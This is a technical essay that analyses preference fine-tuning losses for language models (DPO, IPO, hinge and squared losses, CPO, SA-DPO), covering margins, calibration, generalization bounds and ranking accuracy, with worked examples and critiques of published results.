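Held-out loss can rise while held-out accuracy improves. If ŵ misranks even one held-out pair, the loss on that pair grows with the weights, and the average held-out loss eventually rises like log t, although the number of errors can still fall. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. A falling error is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result that the expected loss on new data becomes infinite, because a model can rank well while being far too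 confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

### What the hinge and the squared loss fit

The hinge loss is zero for any weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1, so it has many solutions on separable data. Adding a very small penalty on the size of the weights selects the shortest solution, ŵ. The hinge loss can thus reach the direction of ŵ with finite weights, while the logistic loss only approaches it.

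The squared loss has to hit the target exactly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, solved IPO for log-linear policies, which give the linear margin assumed above. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model produces such a policy. With a uniform reference model and equal weight on every pair, the solution is ordinary least squares:

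w = (1/(2τ)) · (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀ1,

where each row of S is the feature difference z of one pair and 1 is a column of ones. (When there are too few pairs for the inverse to exist, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest exact fit.)

The target 1/(2τ) only scales the weights, so changing τ doesn't change the sign of any margin. The same is true of β in the other losses, which depend on β and w only through the product βw. In a log-linear model trained to its optimum, β controls the distance from the reference model but doesn't affect the accuracy of the implicit reward. If held-out accuracy varies with β in real runs, the cause must involve incomplete training, the optimizer or the network's nonlinearity.

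### A worked example with two pairs

Take two training pairs with feature differences (1, 0) and (4, 1), and set β = 1 so that the target margin is 1.

With the hinge loss, the first weight must be at least 1 for the pair (1, 0) to reach the target margin of 1. The shortest weight vector that achieves this is (1, 0), which gives the pair (4, 1) a margin of 4. Under gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero, the first weight grows without limit and the second levels off near 0.14, so the direction of the weight vector also approaches (1, 0).

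The squared loss requires both margins to equal 1. The first weight must again be 1, which alone would give the easy pair, (4, 1), a margin of 4, so the second weight must be −3 to bring that margin down to 1. This negative weight comes entirely from the penalty on overshoot. Nothing in the labels suggests that annotators dislike the second feature, since the chosen response has more of it in the only training pair where it differs.

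Now consider a new pair with feature difference (1, 1).

| Training | Weights | Margin of (1, 0) | Margin of (4, 1) | Smallest training margin / ‖w‖ | Margin of new pair (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, shortest weights | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Logistic, some way along | (5, 0.14) | 5 | 20.1 | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| Squared, to the end | (1, −3) | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | −2 |
| Squared, stopped early | (0.32, −0.10) | 0.32 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

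The hinge and logistic solutions rank the new pair correctly, but the fully trained squared-loss solution ranks it incorrectly. The hinge and squared-loss solutions have the same smallest raw margin on the training pairs, so that margin would not have predicted the difference. Their normalized margins differ by a factor of three.

Gradient descent on the truncated quadratic loss, which doesn't penalize overshoot, takes the weights from zero to about (1, 0.04) in small steps. These weights rank the new pair correctly, which confirms that the penalty on overshoot caused the error. With the hinge loss and no penalty on the weights, gradient descent stops at nearly the same point, (1, 0.05).

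With the squared loss, early stopping keeps the new pair correctly ranked because the weights move slowly in the direction that eventually misranks it. Let t be the sum of the learning rates so far. Both training pairs initially push the weights roughly in the direction (4, 1), and 97% of the movement in that direction is complete by t = 0.1. Lowering the easy pair's margin while still raising the other's requires moving the weights roughly along (1, −4). This changes the training margins very little, so gradient descent converges about 320 times more slowly in that direction. The model ranks the new pair correctly until t = 1.4, when the training loss has dropped from 2 to 0.40, but the slow part of the fit is 95% complete only at t = 27. Stopping between t = 0.1 and t = 1.4, as in the last row of the table (t = 0.5), gives a model that ranks all three pairs correctly.

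Different true weights can favour the squared loss. If the true weights were (1, −1), both training labels would be the same, but the correct margin of a new pair (1, 2) would be −1. Of the two solutions, only the squared one gets this sign right. The squared loss does well when the training pairs' true reward gaps are similar, and badly when some pairs are much easier than others. With separate targets of 1 and 4 for the two pairs, it would have found the weights (1, 0) exactly.

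### With enough features the solutions coincide

The example has as many features as pairs, and models with far more features than pairs can behave differently. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that for independent, equally strong Gaussian features, the maximum-margin and least-squares solutions are identical with high probability once the number of features exceeds about 10 n ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Every training example is then a support vector, and the hinge, logistic and squared losses all lead to the same classifier.

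Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, found that the threshold for such features is 2n log n, and in experiments they found the same transition for a wide range of other distributions. When the number of features is only proportional to n, the support vector machine and linear regression solutions almost never coincide.

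They also show that the two solutions coincide if and only if each training pair has a margin below 1 when the squared loss is fit to the other pairs with the shortest possible weights. In the two-pair example, fitting (1, 0) alone gives (4, 1) a margin of 4, so the condition fails. The solutions differ when training on the other pairs is enough to push a pair's margin past the target.

Suppose each training pair also has a private feature of strength 2 that the other pair lacks, so that the differences become (1, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 1, 0, 2). The left-out margins fall to 0.8 and 0.19, and the two solutions become identical, with weights of about (0.24, 0.01, 0.38, 0.02). These weights rank the new pair (1, 1, 0, 0) correctly. Changing the weights on the private features adjusts each training margin without distorting the weights that matter for other pairs.

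It is unclear whether language models are in this regime. For 10,000 preference pairs, the threshold is about 184,000 independent features of equal strength. A linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter model's embeddings has only a few thousand features. Full fine-tuning adjusts billions of parameters, but their effects are strongly correlated, and the threshold applies to an effective number of features that can be much smaller than the actual number. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) links this line of research to the observation that squared and cross-entropy losses perform comparably in modern deep learning. Muthukumar and colleagues cite a comparison by Hui and Belkin in which the squared loss did slightly better on most classification tasks. The failure in the two-pair example is therefore possible but far from inevitable.

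### When the bound says little about the error

A large normalized margin guarantees a low test error only if the generalization bound is tight enough to be informative, and often it isn't. Muthukumar and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers on 32 examples while increasing the number of features. In one setup, the features were independent and only one determined the label. In the other, every feature was a noisy copy of the same signal. The normalized margin rose in both, but the test error rose with the independent features and fell with the noisy copies. The bound stayed above 100% because the feature vectors grew longer as the margin rose, which cancelled the benefit of the larger margin.

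*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) reports a similar mismatch in an exact high-dimensional analysis. The margin and the test error both fell as the number of features per example decreased toward the point where the data were barely separable, although classical margin theory suggests that a smaller margin should mean more errors.

These counterexamples compare models with different features, so a larger normalized margin may still tend to mean better generalization when the features are fixed. But they show that we can't treat a margin as an estimate of accuracy, even after normalizing it.

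### Bounds for DPO itself

The theorem of Wills and colleagues applies to DPO's logistic loss directly, and the accuracy it concerns is that of the implicit reward. To get a guarantee from finite data, they clip every implicit reward to lie between −B and B, so that no margin can exceed 2B. With probability at least 1 − α, the expected loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at most

approximation error + I/24 + 8ℜ + 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/α)/(2n)).

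As the network gets larger, the approximation error shrinks, but the Rademacher complexity ℜ, which measures how well the clipped networks can fit random labels, may grow.

The last term grows with the cap B. With 10,000 pairs and α = 0.05, it is 0.06 for B = 1 and 0.27 for B = 5. A tighter cap improves this part of the guarantee, but the cap must be wide enough to contain the scores that best describe the true preferences. The finite-sample theorem doesn't cover DPO as developers normally run it, because the logistic loss doesn't enforce a cap. The theorem also excludes unanimous preferences, for which the optimal margin is infinite.

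The triangle-curl, I, measures how far the preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model. For three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero if the preferences come from differences between scores. I is the average of the square of this sum over random triples. Neither a larger network nor a different margin loss would reduce I, since all of these losses use differences between implicit rewards.

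A model can rank responses correctly even when it has excess loss. Suppose annotators pick the better of any two responses 90% of the time, however large the difference in quality. The log-odds are then always ±2.2, and every triple has a sum of ±2.2, so I is 4.8 and contributes 0.2 to the bound on the loss. Wills and colleagues show that the shortfall in accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which here allows a shortfall of 63 percentage points. Yet a model that gives better responses higher scores would rank every pair correctly. For data like these, the guarantee is too loose to be a useful guide to accuracy.

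### The true reward gap and the choice of comparisons

Another approach starts from the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Simplified, their bound is

accuracy ≥ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − constant · complexity / (k² · λ),

for whichever k makes the right side largest. The true margin is the difference between the two responses' target rewards, not the margin that the trained model reports. If the true gap is large, a moderate estimation error won't reverse the ranking. Widening the model's own margins during training does nothing for this term.

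The connectivity λ measures how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. It is the smallest value, over any two candidate reward functions, of their squared disagreement on the training pairs divided by their squared disagreement on the test responses. When λ is near zero, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still rank test pairs differently.

For linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. The corresponding matrix in the two-pair example, SᵀS, has eigenvalues of 17.9 and 0.056. The smaller eigenvalue's eigenvector is close to (1, −4), the direction along which the squared loss slowly went wrong. The training pairs contain very little information about that direction, but the new pair depends on it heavily.

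Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of the true margin on synthetic data with 16 items and a known reward function. Replacing the rewards with evenly spaced ranks kept the order but widened the smallest gaps, and accuracy rose, especially with few training pairs. They then changed how the rejected responses were sampled. Choosing extremely bad or extremely good ones lowered both connectivity and accuracy. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it helped only when the true margins were already large enough.

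The test on real data used four linear reward models, each trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings of 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. All four were evaluated on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which a strong reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
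| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP produced the smallest margins but outperformed both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF by about four points. Those two datasets focus on safety, and their comparisons overlap little with UltraFeedback's general instructions. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the results either, because SHP had the highest connectivity but did worse than UltraFeedback.

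Four datasets are too few to separate the two factors, especially as they also differ in who labelled them and how. The table uses learned margins because the true ones are unknown. These margins aren't divided by the size of the weights, so a model with larger weights would have larger margins without ranking any better. The experiment does show that the raw margin is a poor guide to generalization when the datasets differ.

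*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines a common recipe that changes both margin and connectivity. A model generates N responses to a prompt, and the best one becomes the chosen response. The paper proves that, in an idealized version of this recipe, margins grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially toward a low floor because the chosen responses all come from the top of the quality range. On synthetic data, a large N was best when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback, a large N also helped with few pairs, and its advantage faded as the data grew but never reversed.

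### Predictions for each loss

For DPO's logistic loss, the linear theory predicts that growing margins alone won't worsen the ranking of new pairs, even after long training on consistent labels. Held-out loss should rise well before held-out accuracy falls, if accuracy falls at all. When labels conflict, the data are no longer separable, so the optimal margins are finite even without a target. A fixed target shift should matter in a short run, but its effect should shrink as training continues.

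A model trained with the hinge loss should rank held-out pairs about as accurately as one from a long DPO run, with a lower KL divergence from the reference model.

The prediction for IPO depends on the most conditions. Its ranking should get worse when the data mix close pairs with very easy ones, the pairs share most of their features, and training continues until the margins on the easy pairs have fallen back to the target. With a single epoch, a small learning rate or a target too large to reach, the penalty on overshoot has little effect, and IPO should rank pairs much as the truncated quadratic loss does. Comparing the two losses on the same data, at increasing numbers of epochs, would test this.

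None of the three losses can supply information that the training comparisons lack. If the test pairs differ in ways that the training pairs never do, the theory of Pukdee and colleagues predicts that collecting different comparisons will help more than changing the shape of the loss.

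## Does a low training loss mean that pairs are ranked correctly?

Preference fine-tuning lowers a surrogate loss in the hope of ranking more pairs correctly. Statisticians call a loss classification-calibrated if minimizing it always gives a positive margin to the response most annotators prefer. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) proved in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that a convex loss has this property exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative.

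A convex loss f is calibrated if its slope at zero, f′(0), is negative. When annotators prefer the first response with probability p, the expected loss p · f(u) + (1 − p) · f(−u) has a slope of (2p − 1) · f′(0) at u = 0. If p is above one half, this slope is negative, so the expected loss, which is also convex, has its minimum at a positive margin. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all slope downward at zero, so all three are calibrated. A target shift preserves calibration because the shifted loss falls at least as steeply at zero.

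Bartlett and colleagues also bounded the error rate when the loss is only close to its minimum. If the average loss exceeds its minimum by ε, the error rate exceeds its own minimum by at most ε for the hinge loss and √ε for the squared loss. For the logistic loss, the bound is √(2ε), which Wills and colleagues use for DPO. An excess loss of 0.02 allows up to 2 percentage points of avoidable error for the hinge loss, 14 for the squared loss and 20 for the logistic loss.

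These guarantees assume that the model can set every margin freely. They also cover only the sign of the margin, which can differ from the sign of the trained model's own preference.

### When the margin is right and the ranking is wrong

Let d be the trained model's log-probability gap, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let d_ref be the same gap in the reference model. Then

d = d_ref + ρ.

The margin is correct when ρ is positive, but the model gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one only if ρ exceeds −d_ref.

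Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −120, so that d_ref = −30. A hinge loss with β = 0.1 reaches zero at ρ = 10, and the pair then contributes no gradient. The rejected response is still ahead by 20 nats, which makes it about 485 million times as likely as the chosen one. IPO with τ = 0.1 has a target of 5 nats and would leave the chosen response 25 nats behind. DPO's gradient never reaches zero, so it continues to increase ρ, and the order flips at ρ = 30. By then the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, and the gradient with respect to ρ is about a tenth of its starting value.

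*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues) gives an exact condition for correct ranking. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most log(1 + exp(−βc)). The table gives this threshold at β = 0.1, along with the hinge and squared losses at the point where the order flips.

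| Reference model's lead for the rejected response (nats) | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0 | 81 |

In the last two rows, the hinge loss can be zero with the pair ranked in either order. The squared loss would have to rise from zero to 4 or 81 before the order flipped, whereas training lowers the loss. For IPO, Chen and colleagues proved that zero loss implies a wrong ranking whenever c exceeds the target of 1/(2τ). They note that IPO would need either a target large enough for the worst pair or a separate target for each pair that depends on the reference model.

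The loss can also be high when a pair is ranked correctly. If the reference model favours the chosen response by 30 nats and training reduces that lead to 1 nat, the DPO loss is 2.95, even though the trained model still favours the chosen response.

*Continued musing on DPO* makes the same point with a hinge version of DPO whose target for d is d_ref. If the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly, the new model only has to be less wrong about that pair. Cho concludes that DPO learns mainly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. This is too strong for the logistic loss, which weights every pair equally at the start of training, although d has to change more for badly ranked pairs before they are ranked correctly.

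### Rankings before and after DPO

Published models show little sign that DPO corrects rankings. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, using Alpaca Farm validation pairs that each had several human votes. After DPO, this ranking accuracy rose from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr-7B and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tülu 2 7B. With log-probabilities divided by response length, accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% for both models.

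Ranking accuracies below 50% are partly due to length. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability, so a model can give a short bad answer a higher probability than the chosen response without being likely to write it. These models may also never have trained on similar pairs. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

DPO can lower the loss without correcting most of the wrongly ranked pairs. In a controlled experiment, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B were trained on HH-RLHF with three random seeds each, and 1,000 of the training pairs were tracked. At the step with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after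 the validation loss had started to climb. The pairs that were hardest to flip had much longer responses, as expected if gaps in total log-probability grow with length.

Perfect optimization would not correct every pair either. If annotators prefer the chosen response with probability p and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF has

d = d_ref + (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

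At β = 0.1, a 90–10 split adds 22 nats, too few to correct the ranking of the pair that starts 30 nats behind. Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an ideal ranking accuracy for each model, trying values of β from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr, the ideal ranged from 90% to 100%, while the measured accuracy was 42%. The 90% figure seems inconsistent with the formula, because at β = 10 even a unanimous pair (which they treat as 99.9% agreement) moves by only 0.7 nats, which should leave most wrong rankings unchanged. The gap between ideal and actual accuracy may therefore be smaller than they report.

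### Is a negative target a flaw in DPO?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* attributes the problem to a failure in DPO's derivation. It defines an "undesirable solution space" of models with d above d_ref but below zero. These models have improved on the reference model but still prefer the rejected response. It argues that the two methods have different objectives if the RLHF optimum itself ranks a pair wrongly. In that case, RLHF settles at a negative d, while DPO keeps raising d without limit.

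That conflicts with the formula above, in which DPO and RLHF share an optimum whichever response the reference model ranks higher. DPO raises d without limit only when all the labels on a pair agree. According to an appendix in the paper itself, DPO's substitution of the optimal policy is valid for either sign of d. So the difference between the methods is the overconfidence that Azar and colleagues described, which also affects pairs that the reference model ranks correctly.

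In the paper's measurements, the log-probability gap of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs had a standard deviation of 47 nats. At β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum would misrank 45.5% of the pairs. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that about 37% of pairs start more than 10 nats in the wrong direction. A hinge loss with β = 0.1 has a target of 10 nats, so it could reach zero on the whole training set and leave more than a third of it misranked. With β = 0.01 the target is 100 nats, and only about 1% of pairs would remain misranked.

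The 45.5% misranking rate depends on the scale of the rewards. The average reward difference, divided by β, was 0.2 nats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a preference of 50.5%, barely above chance, so the reward scores are probably on a different scale from Bradley–Terry rewards. With a reward difference of 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement, the same normal approximation still gives a misranking rate of about 30%.

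As a remedy, the paper proposes Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts a shift from DPO's margin:

γ · [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Pairs with low probability under the reference model get larger shifts. As written, the formula is unusable for whole responses, since a response with a log-probability of −40 has a probability whose reciprocal is above 10¹⁷. Any γ of ordinary size would then give every pair the same constant push. The reported results vary with γ, so the implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

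To test CPO with poor reference models, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs with either DPO or CPO. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0%. CPO's were much higher, at 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3%.

It is less clear that CPO's advantage comes from removing negative targets. A simpler baseline removes them directly by raising every negative d_ref to zero before applying the DPO loss. With the ordinary reference model, this baseline had a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO, so much of CPO's advantage must come from something else about its shifts. The paper also proposes a second loss, E-CPOC, which adds just enough shift to keep the target for d above a chosen minimum, but it includes no experiments with this loss.

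### Consistency for a restricted class of models

A real language model also can't set every margin freely. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study what becomes of calibration when training chooses from a restricted class of models. They look for a guarantee of the form

excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss),

where "excess" means the amount above the best that the class can achieve, and Γ is a function that goes to zero with its argument. (The full statement has correction terms, which vanish in the example below.) The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class and every distribution of pairs.

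Mohri and Zhong prove that no such guarantee exists for a class of models with three properties. First, for any single pair, the class contains a model that ranks it correctly. Second, the class includes a model that scores all responses equally, which in DPO is the reference model. Third, for any ε, however small, there is some pair of responses whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than ε. They intend the third property to describe near-synonyms.

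The proof needs only one such pair:

1. Let all the data consist of this pair, always with the same label.
2. The model with equal scores has a loss of f(0). It counts as wrong, because the proof resolves the tie against the label.
3. The best model in the class has a loss of at least f(ε).
4. As ε shrinks, f(0) − f(ε) goes to zero, but the ranking error of the equal-scores model stays at 100%.

With the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the excess loss is 0.005. Γ would have to map arbitrarily small excess losses to an error of 1, so Γ can't go to zero as the excess loss does.

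In Mohri and Zhong's example, only the excess loss goes to zero, although they summarize it as showing that a surrogate loss can go to zero while the ranking error stays high. The loss itself stays near 0.69, because no model in the class can do better. A low loss does limit the number of errors. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so if the average DPO loss on the training pairs is 0.1, at most 14% of them can have such a margin. For the hinge and squared losses, the share of wrong margins is at most the average loss. All of this concerns margins relative to the reference model, and no similar bound holds for the order of the probabilities.

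Another theorem in the same paper makes this much less of a concern for DPO. It assumes a finite set of pairs with consistent labels, and a model that can rank them all correctly and scale up its logits (the scores from which it computes token probabilities). DPO can then make every margin arbitrarily large, and a loss near zero implies a perfect ranking. Such a model can also separate any pair it ranks correctly by more than any fixed ε, so the two theorems describe different kinds of model. The negative one is relevant when something limits how much training can change the model, such as small adapter matrices or a short run.

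### What a target adds to the guarantee

Mohri and Zhong first restore consistency by requiring every model in the class to separate every pair by at least γ. The logistic loss then has a guarantee with the factor 1/γ, when margins include β. But if a model with continuous scores ranks one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for others, it must score them equally somewhere in between. Continuous neural networks can therefore satisfy the requirement only if they rank each pair of responses the same way for every prompt.

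Their practical version puts the target inside the loss instead, as f(u − γ). If f never increases, a misranked pair has a shifted loss of at least f(−γ), so

share of misranked pairs ≤ average shifted loss / f(−γ).

Subtracting the best achievable values gives their main bound:

excess ranking error ≤ excess shifted loss / f(−γ) + A,

where A is the cost of asking for margins that the class can't reach. For the logistic loss, the factor 1/f(−γ) falls from 1.44 with no target to 0.76 at γ = 1 and 0.20 at γ = 5.

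A larger target shrinks the factor but increases the shifted loss, so the bound can rise or fall. If a model gives every pair a margin of 2, it makes no errors, but the first inequality only limits its error to 18% with no target, 24% at γ = 1 and 61% at γ = 5. For badly misranked pairs, a larger target reduces how much each one adds to the bound.

The target also doesn't help with the near-identical pair that motivated it. If no model can separate the two responses by more than 0.01, then at γ = 5 the term A is 0.998, so the bound still allows an error of nearly 100%. The paper describes a target as "necessary" for consistency, but its positive theorem gives a bound that also holds without a target and is uninformative in this hardest case even with one.

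### The margin-capacity profile

To compare losses when a target is out of reach, Mohri and Zhong suppose that no margin can exceed a capacity K. The best shifted loss is then f(K − γ), and they call the ratio

f(K − γ) / f(−γ)

the margin-capacity profile. It is the smallest error that the bound can guarantee, and lower is better. For the polynomial hinge max(0, 1 − u)^k with γ above K, it equals (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. The family includes the ordinary hinge (k = 1), the truncated quadratic or squared hinge (k = 2) and the cubic hinge (k = 3). For the logistic loss it is approximately 1 − K/γ.

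With a capacity of 5 and a target of 9, the approximation for the logistic loss gives 0.44 and the exact value is 0.45. The table also includes a target of 4, which is within the model's capacity.

| Loss | Target 4 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 0.50 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.125 |
| Logistic | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses with steeper penalties for large errors suit models of limited capacity, and they rank the cubic hinge first, then the squared loss, then DPO's loss. But the model used for these numbers ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 5. The profile measures how loose the guarantee is, and lowering the target to 4 tightens the guarantee more than any change of loss does.

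The paper still advises making γ as large as stable optimization permits, because language models have very large capacities. For a capacity of 5 and an excess loss of 0.1, the logistic bound on the error is lowest at a target of about 2.3, where it is 7%, and rises to 46% at a target of 9. So the advice depends on capacity being practically unlimited, in which case the differences between the losses' profiles no longer matter.

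Using a very large margin also conflicts with the purpose of IPO, whose target is meant to keep the model near the reference. The two recommendations differ because the consistency bounds count misranked pairs but don't penalize a large KL divergence, so they don't penalize a very large margin either.

IPO doesn't quite fit the theory either. Mohri and Zhong interpret it as a squared loss with a built-in target and attribute IPO's robustness to that target, but their theorem assumes a loss that never increases as the margin grows, and IPO's loss increases beyond the target. The inequality for misranked pairs still holds, since it needs only the falling part of the curve. But correctly ranked pairs add more to the bound as their margins grow past the target. With a target of 1, a pair at a margin of 3 has a squared loss of 4, so it adds the equivalent of four errors to the bound even though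 it is ranked correctly.

Steep penalties are risky when labels are wrong. The gradient of an unshifted cubic hinge has magnitude 3(1 − u)², which is 36 times as large at u = −5 as at zero. Losses such as the Savage loss avoid this by levelling off, and their profiles approach 1 as the target grows.

### Targets scaled by semantic distance

Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) is another logistic loss with a separate shift for each pair. The shift grows with the difference in meaning, so near-synonyms get a smaller one:

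−log σ(u − τΔ(y_w, y_l)).

In the main experiments, Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, and τ is a scale (unrelated to IPO's τ). The paper also suggests using edit distance for code, or the gap between a reward model's scores. Using the reward gap would make the loss much like ODPO.

They argue that a uniform target's guarantee "explodes" when a dataset contains a pair of near-synonyms, but for the logistic loss the factor in this guarantee can't exceed 1.44, its value without any target. Their theorem for distance-scaled targets also applies to a different loss, in which each pair's term is divided by f(−τΔ). The SA-DPO formula omits this division.

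SA-DPO relaxes the target for similar pairs only relative to a uniform shift. Plain DPO has no shift, so SA-DPO pushes at least as hard as DPO on every pair at the same margin. This matters for the paper's synonym test, which trained Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and a margin of 1.70, and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003 and a margin of 6.32. According to the paper, DPO stalled because it had to learn an arbitrary preference between synonyms, and SA-DPO avoided this by relaxing its target.

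The margins suggest the opposite, because SA-DPO separated the synonyms almost four times as far as DPO did. A method that did not separate synonyms would have finished with margins near zero and a DPO loss near 0.69, which would have counted as stalling by the paper's standard.

The shift is also too small to explain the difference. A loss of 0.003 at a margin of 6.32 implies a shift of about 0.5. A shift of that size would have raised DPO's margin from 1.70 to about 2.05 in the same amount of training, by Kruzhilov's single-pair calculation, and reaching 6.32 would have taken roughly 55 times as long. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, so it is only a rough check, but the runs probably differed in some other way.

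### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

Mohri and Zhong tested the margin-capacity profile by training on HH-RLHF for 550 steps, with a target of 1 and small adapter matrices. The final accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. They don't specify whether these figures are for training or held-out data.

These accuracies were almost certainly measured on the training data. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise, and no model could agree with 99.7% of such labels on pairs it had never seen. If so, the cubic hinge fits the training labels fastest, including the wrong ones, and the lower accuracy of 71.6% may be the better result.

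The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a loss's shape from the effect of its scale. If the target enters each loss as in the theory, the initial gradient has magnitude 0.73 for the logistic loss, 4 for the squared loss and 12 for the cubic hinge, and the paper lists one learning rate for all three. An optimizer such as Adam would cancel much of this difference, but the paper attributes the cubic hinge's speed to its larger gradients.

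The UltraFeedback results do come from test data. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs and split the test pairs at the median semantic distance. The hard subset is the 20% most ambiguous pairs.

| Test pairs | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | SA-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Hard subset | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

The 11-point gain over DPO on the hard subset is weaker support for distance-scaled targets than it seems, because the ambiguous half as a whole gained only 1.8 points. If the hard subset is a fifth of all test pairs (two fifths of the ambiguous half), accuracy on the remaining ambiguous pairs must have fallen from 80% to about 76%. If it is instead a fifth of the ambiguous half, accuracy on the rest fell by half a point. In either case, all of the improvement on similar responses came from the most similar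 ones.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a smaller dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, SA-DPO scored 2.4 points higher than DPO on distinct pairs and 1.9 higher on ambiguous ones. Its lead over SimPO was a little over 1 point on both. PairRM, a model that compares pairs of responses, judged the SA-DPO model's response better than the DPO model's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 conversational prompts. The 95% confidence interval is about 52 to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

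Neither experiment isolates the effect of semantic distance. SimPO uses a uniform target, but it also differs from SA-DPO in having no reference model and in dividing by length. Neither experiment tests DPO with a constant shift of 0.7, the average shift that Mohri and Zhong used in SA-DPO, so the gains could come from adding any shift rather than from basing it on semantic distance.

### Curvature and the size of the margin

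Ranking error depends only on the signs of the gaps, but the trained model's probabilities also depend on their sizes. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse how the quality of the resulting policy is affected by the choice of loss, the data's coverage and the baseline that normalizes the log-likelihoods. Their theory covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and related methods together, without relying on the usual derivation from RLHF.

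The loss affects the policy partly through its curvature. A strongly curved loss rises steeply on both sides of the best margin, so a pair whose loss is near the minimum must have a margin near the best one. With a flat loss, very different margins have nearly the same loss. The table gives the range of log-ratio gaps, at β = 0.1, for which the expected loss on a pair is within 0.01 of its minimum.

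| Agreement between annotators | Logistic (nats) | Hinge (nats) | Squared (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.8 to 2.8 | −10.2 to 10.2 | −1 to 1 |
| 99% | 34 to 64 | 9.9 to 20 | 8.8 to 10.8 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant would change its widths, so the widths can be compared within a column but not directly between columns. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it determines every gap equally well. The logistic loss flattens as agreement rises, so its range is about five times as wide at 99% as at 50%. On an evenly divided pair, the hinge has the same expected loss for every gap from −10 to 10 nats.

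*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* contains a bound with the same dependence. The typical error in d is at most proportional to the square root of the excess loss divided by the smallest curvature on any training pair. For the logistic loss, that curvature is σ(u)σ(−u), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. So once DPO has widened its margins, a low training loss gives very little information about how far the model has moved.

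## What happens to responses outside the training pairs?

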